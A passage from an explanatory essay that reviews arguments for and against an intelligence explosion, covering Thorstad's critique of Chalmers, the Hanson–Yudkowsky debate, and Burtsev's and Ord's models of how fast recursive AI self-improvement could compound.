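Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single data point from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Defining quality by research output avoids the second criticism but not the first. Ord agrees that returns measured over a limited range can't establish whether an explosion will occur, though he counts high returns as some evidence for one.

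Thorstad also argues that ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. As he notes, this is a claim about what a fixed research effort achieves, so it concerns β and can't show that growth will slow when researchers are improving too. He warns that the effect of even slightly diminishing returns becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement, but how large depends on how far θξ is below β. By the time technology has improved a thousandfold, growth will have halved if the gap is 0.1 and fallen by a factor of a thousand if the gap is 1.

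His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are hard to dispute. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think human intelligence is near them. Ord points out that growth could accelerate over a very large range before levelling off. These limits therefore rule out an explosion only if they are close.

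Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. However, the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, which look linear partly because the scale is logarithmic and don't measure how much more research a better system would do.

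Thorstad's remaining objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This objection is the hardest to answer, because superintelligence as Chalmers defines it requires the feedback to stay strong far outside the observed range. Claiming a more modest gain, such as a tenfold improvement in AI researchers, would require much less evidence.

### Better minds or more contributors

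In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection based on their 2008 blog posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree about whether a small group could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson imagines a company that keeps using its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He accepts that tools sometimes improve one another quickly, but says these bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

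The closest real example Hanson knows is the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools for itself. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson attributes this to most tools needing "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few important ones.

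Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks the important difference is how directly a group's output improves its own ability to produce more. He believes this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The team's better ways to edit and share documents left the engineers' minds as they were, but an AI system that improves AI can change the mind doing the research.

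Yudkowsky developed his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report reprinted in the same book. His central question is how much more thinking ability one gains by using thinking to improve minds, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Over a few million years, natural selection produced brains more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, apparently without taking vastly longer for each successive gain. He argues that returns therefore did not diminish steeply on the way to human intelligence.

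This is some evidence that brains were not becoming prohibitively difficult to improve. But natural selection didn't get better at improving them as they improved, so evolution lacked the feedback that ξ measures. The record also ends at the human level.

Hanson's argument against this kind of feedback is strongest for a single team. If a team depends mostly on other people's improvements, making its own members better has little effect on its progress. The feedback could still be strong across a whole industry, where one company's improvements help the others.

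### From one development cycle to the next

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition for acceleration as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / rise in difficulty

The potential gain is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if developers could use it fully. Some of this gain never reaches the next system, for example because people can't check the AI's work quickly enough. The effect of an improvement grows from cycle to cycle if the gain that does reach the next system is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. With headcount fixed, this remaining gain corresponds to θξ/β.

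Suppose a 1% improvement could make later research 4% more productive, but only half of that gain is realized, while rising difficulty lowers productivity by 2.4%. The reproduction number is then 2/2.4, or 0.83. If three-quarters of the gain were realized, it would be 1.25. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by checking and using AI research more efficiently, without a more capable model.

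In Burtsev's main scenarios, difficulty rises steeply as AI approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 however strong the feedback is. In one scenario, the number rises slightly above 1 and drops back before AI reaches the human level, but AI still reaches that level after 13 years instead of 24. A new kind of AI architecture could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so Burtsev chose values that illustrate different outcomes, and these timelines are not forecasts.

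He also extends the model to several organizations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the pair could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Gains in quality could therefore keep producing further gains even if Hanson is right that progress depends on many contributors.

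### The time between rounds

In Burtsev's model, the length of a development cycle limits how fast improvements amplify but doesn't affect whether they do. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. If that number is 1.25, doubling the effect takes at least 3.1 cycles. If better technology improves human researchers mainly through childhood health and schooling, a cycle lasts about 30 years and doubling takes at least 93 years. With the half-year cycle that Burtsev assumes for AI, the minimum is about 19 months.

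People could shorten the human cycle by enhancing adult brains, for instance with drugs or implants. Chalmers expects this to be at most the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biological tissue limits how fast a brain can work and the brain's structure may limit what it can do.

Ord shows that the time between rounds of improvement also determines whether growth can approach infinity at a finite date. He describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems design faster computers for themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The total is finite only because the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If they lasted one year, then half a year, then a third of a year, and so on, their total length would have no limit, and growth could not approach infinity at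 any finite date, however large each improvement was.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents its model from reaching infinity in finite time. Growth can still be extremely fast. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use for AI research, the total number of software doublings eventually rises by 39% during each delay.

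Ord thinks a minimum round length is very likely. Rounds range from seconds, for an AI system redesigning the software that connects a model to its tools, to months for training a new model and decades for inventing a new way to make chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. If no round in Solomonoff's model could be shorter than a month, computers would be 64 times as fast after four years, when their speed becomes infinite in the original model. A year later, they would be about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

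If each round also brings the same percentage improvement, Ord expects growth to accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then stay at a high, constant rate once the rounds reach their minimum length, and finally level off. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, particularly for training new models.
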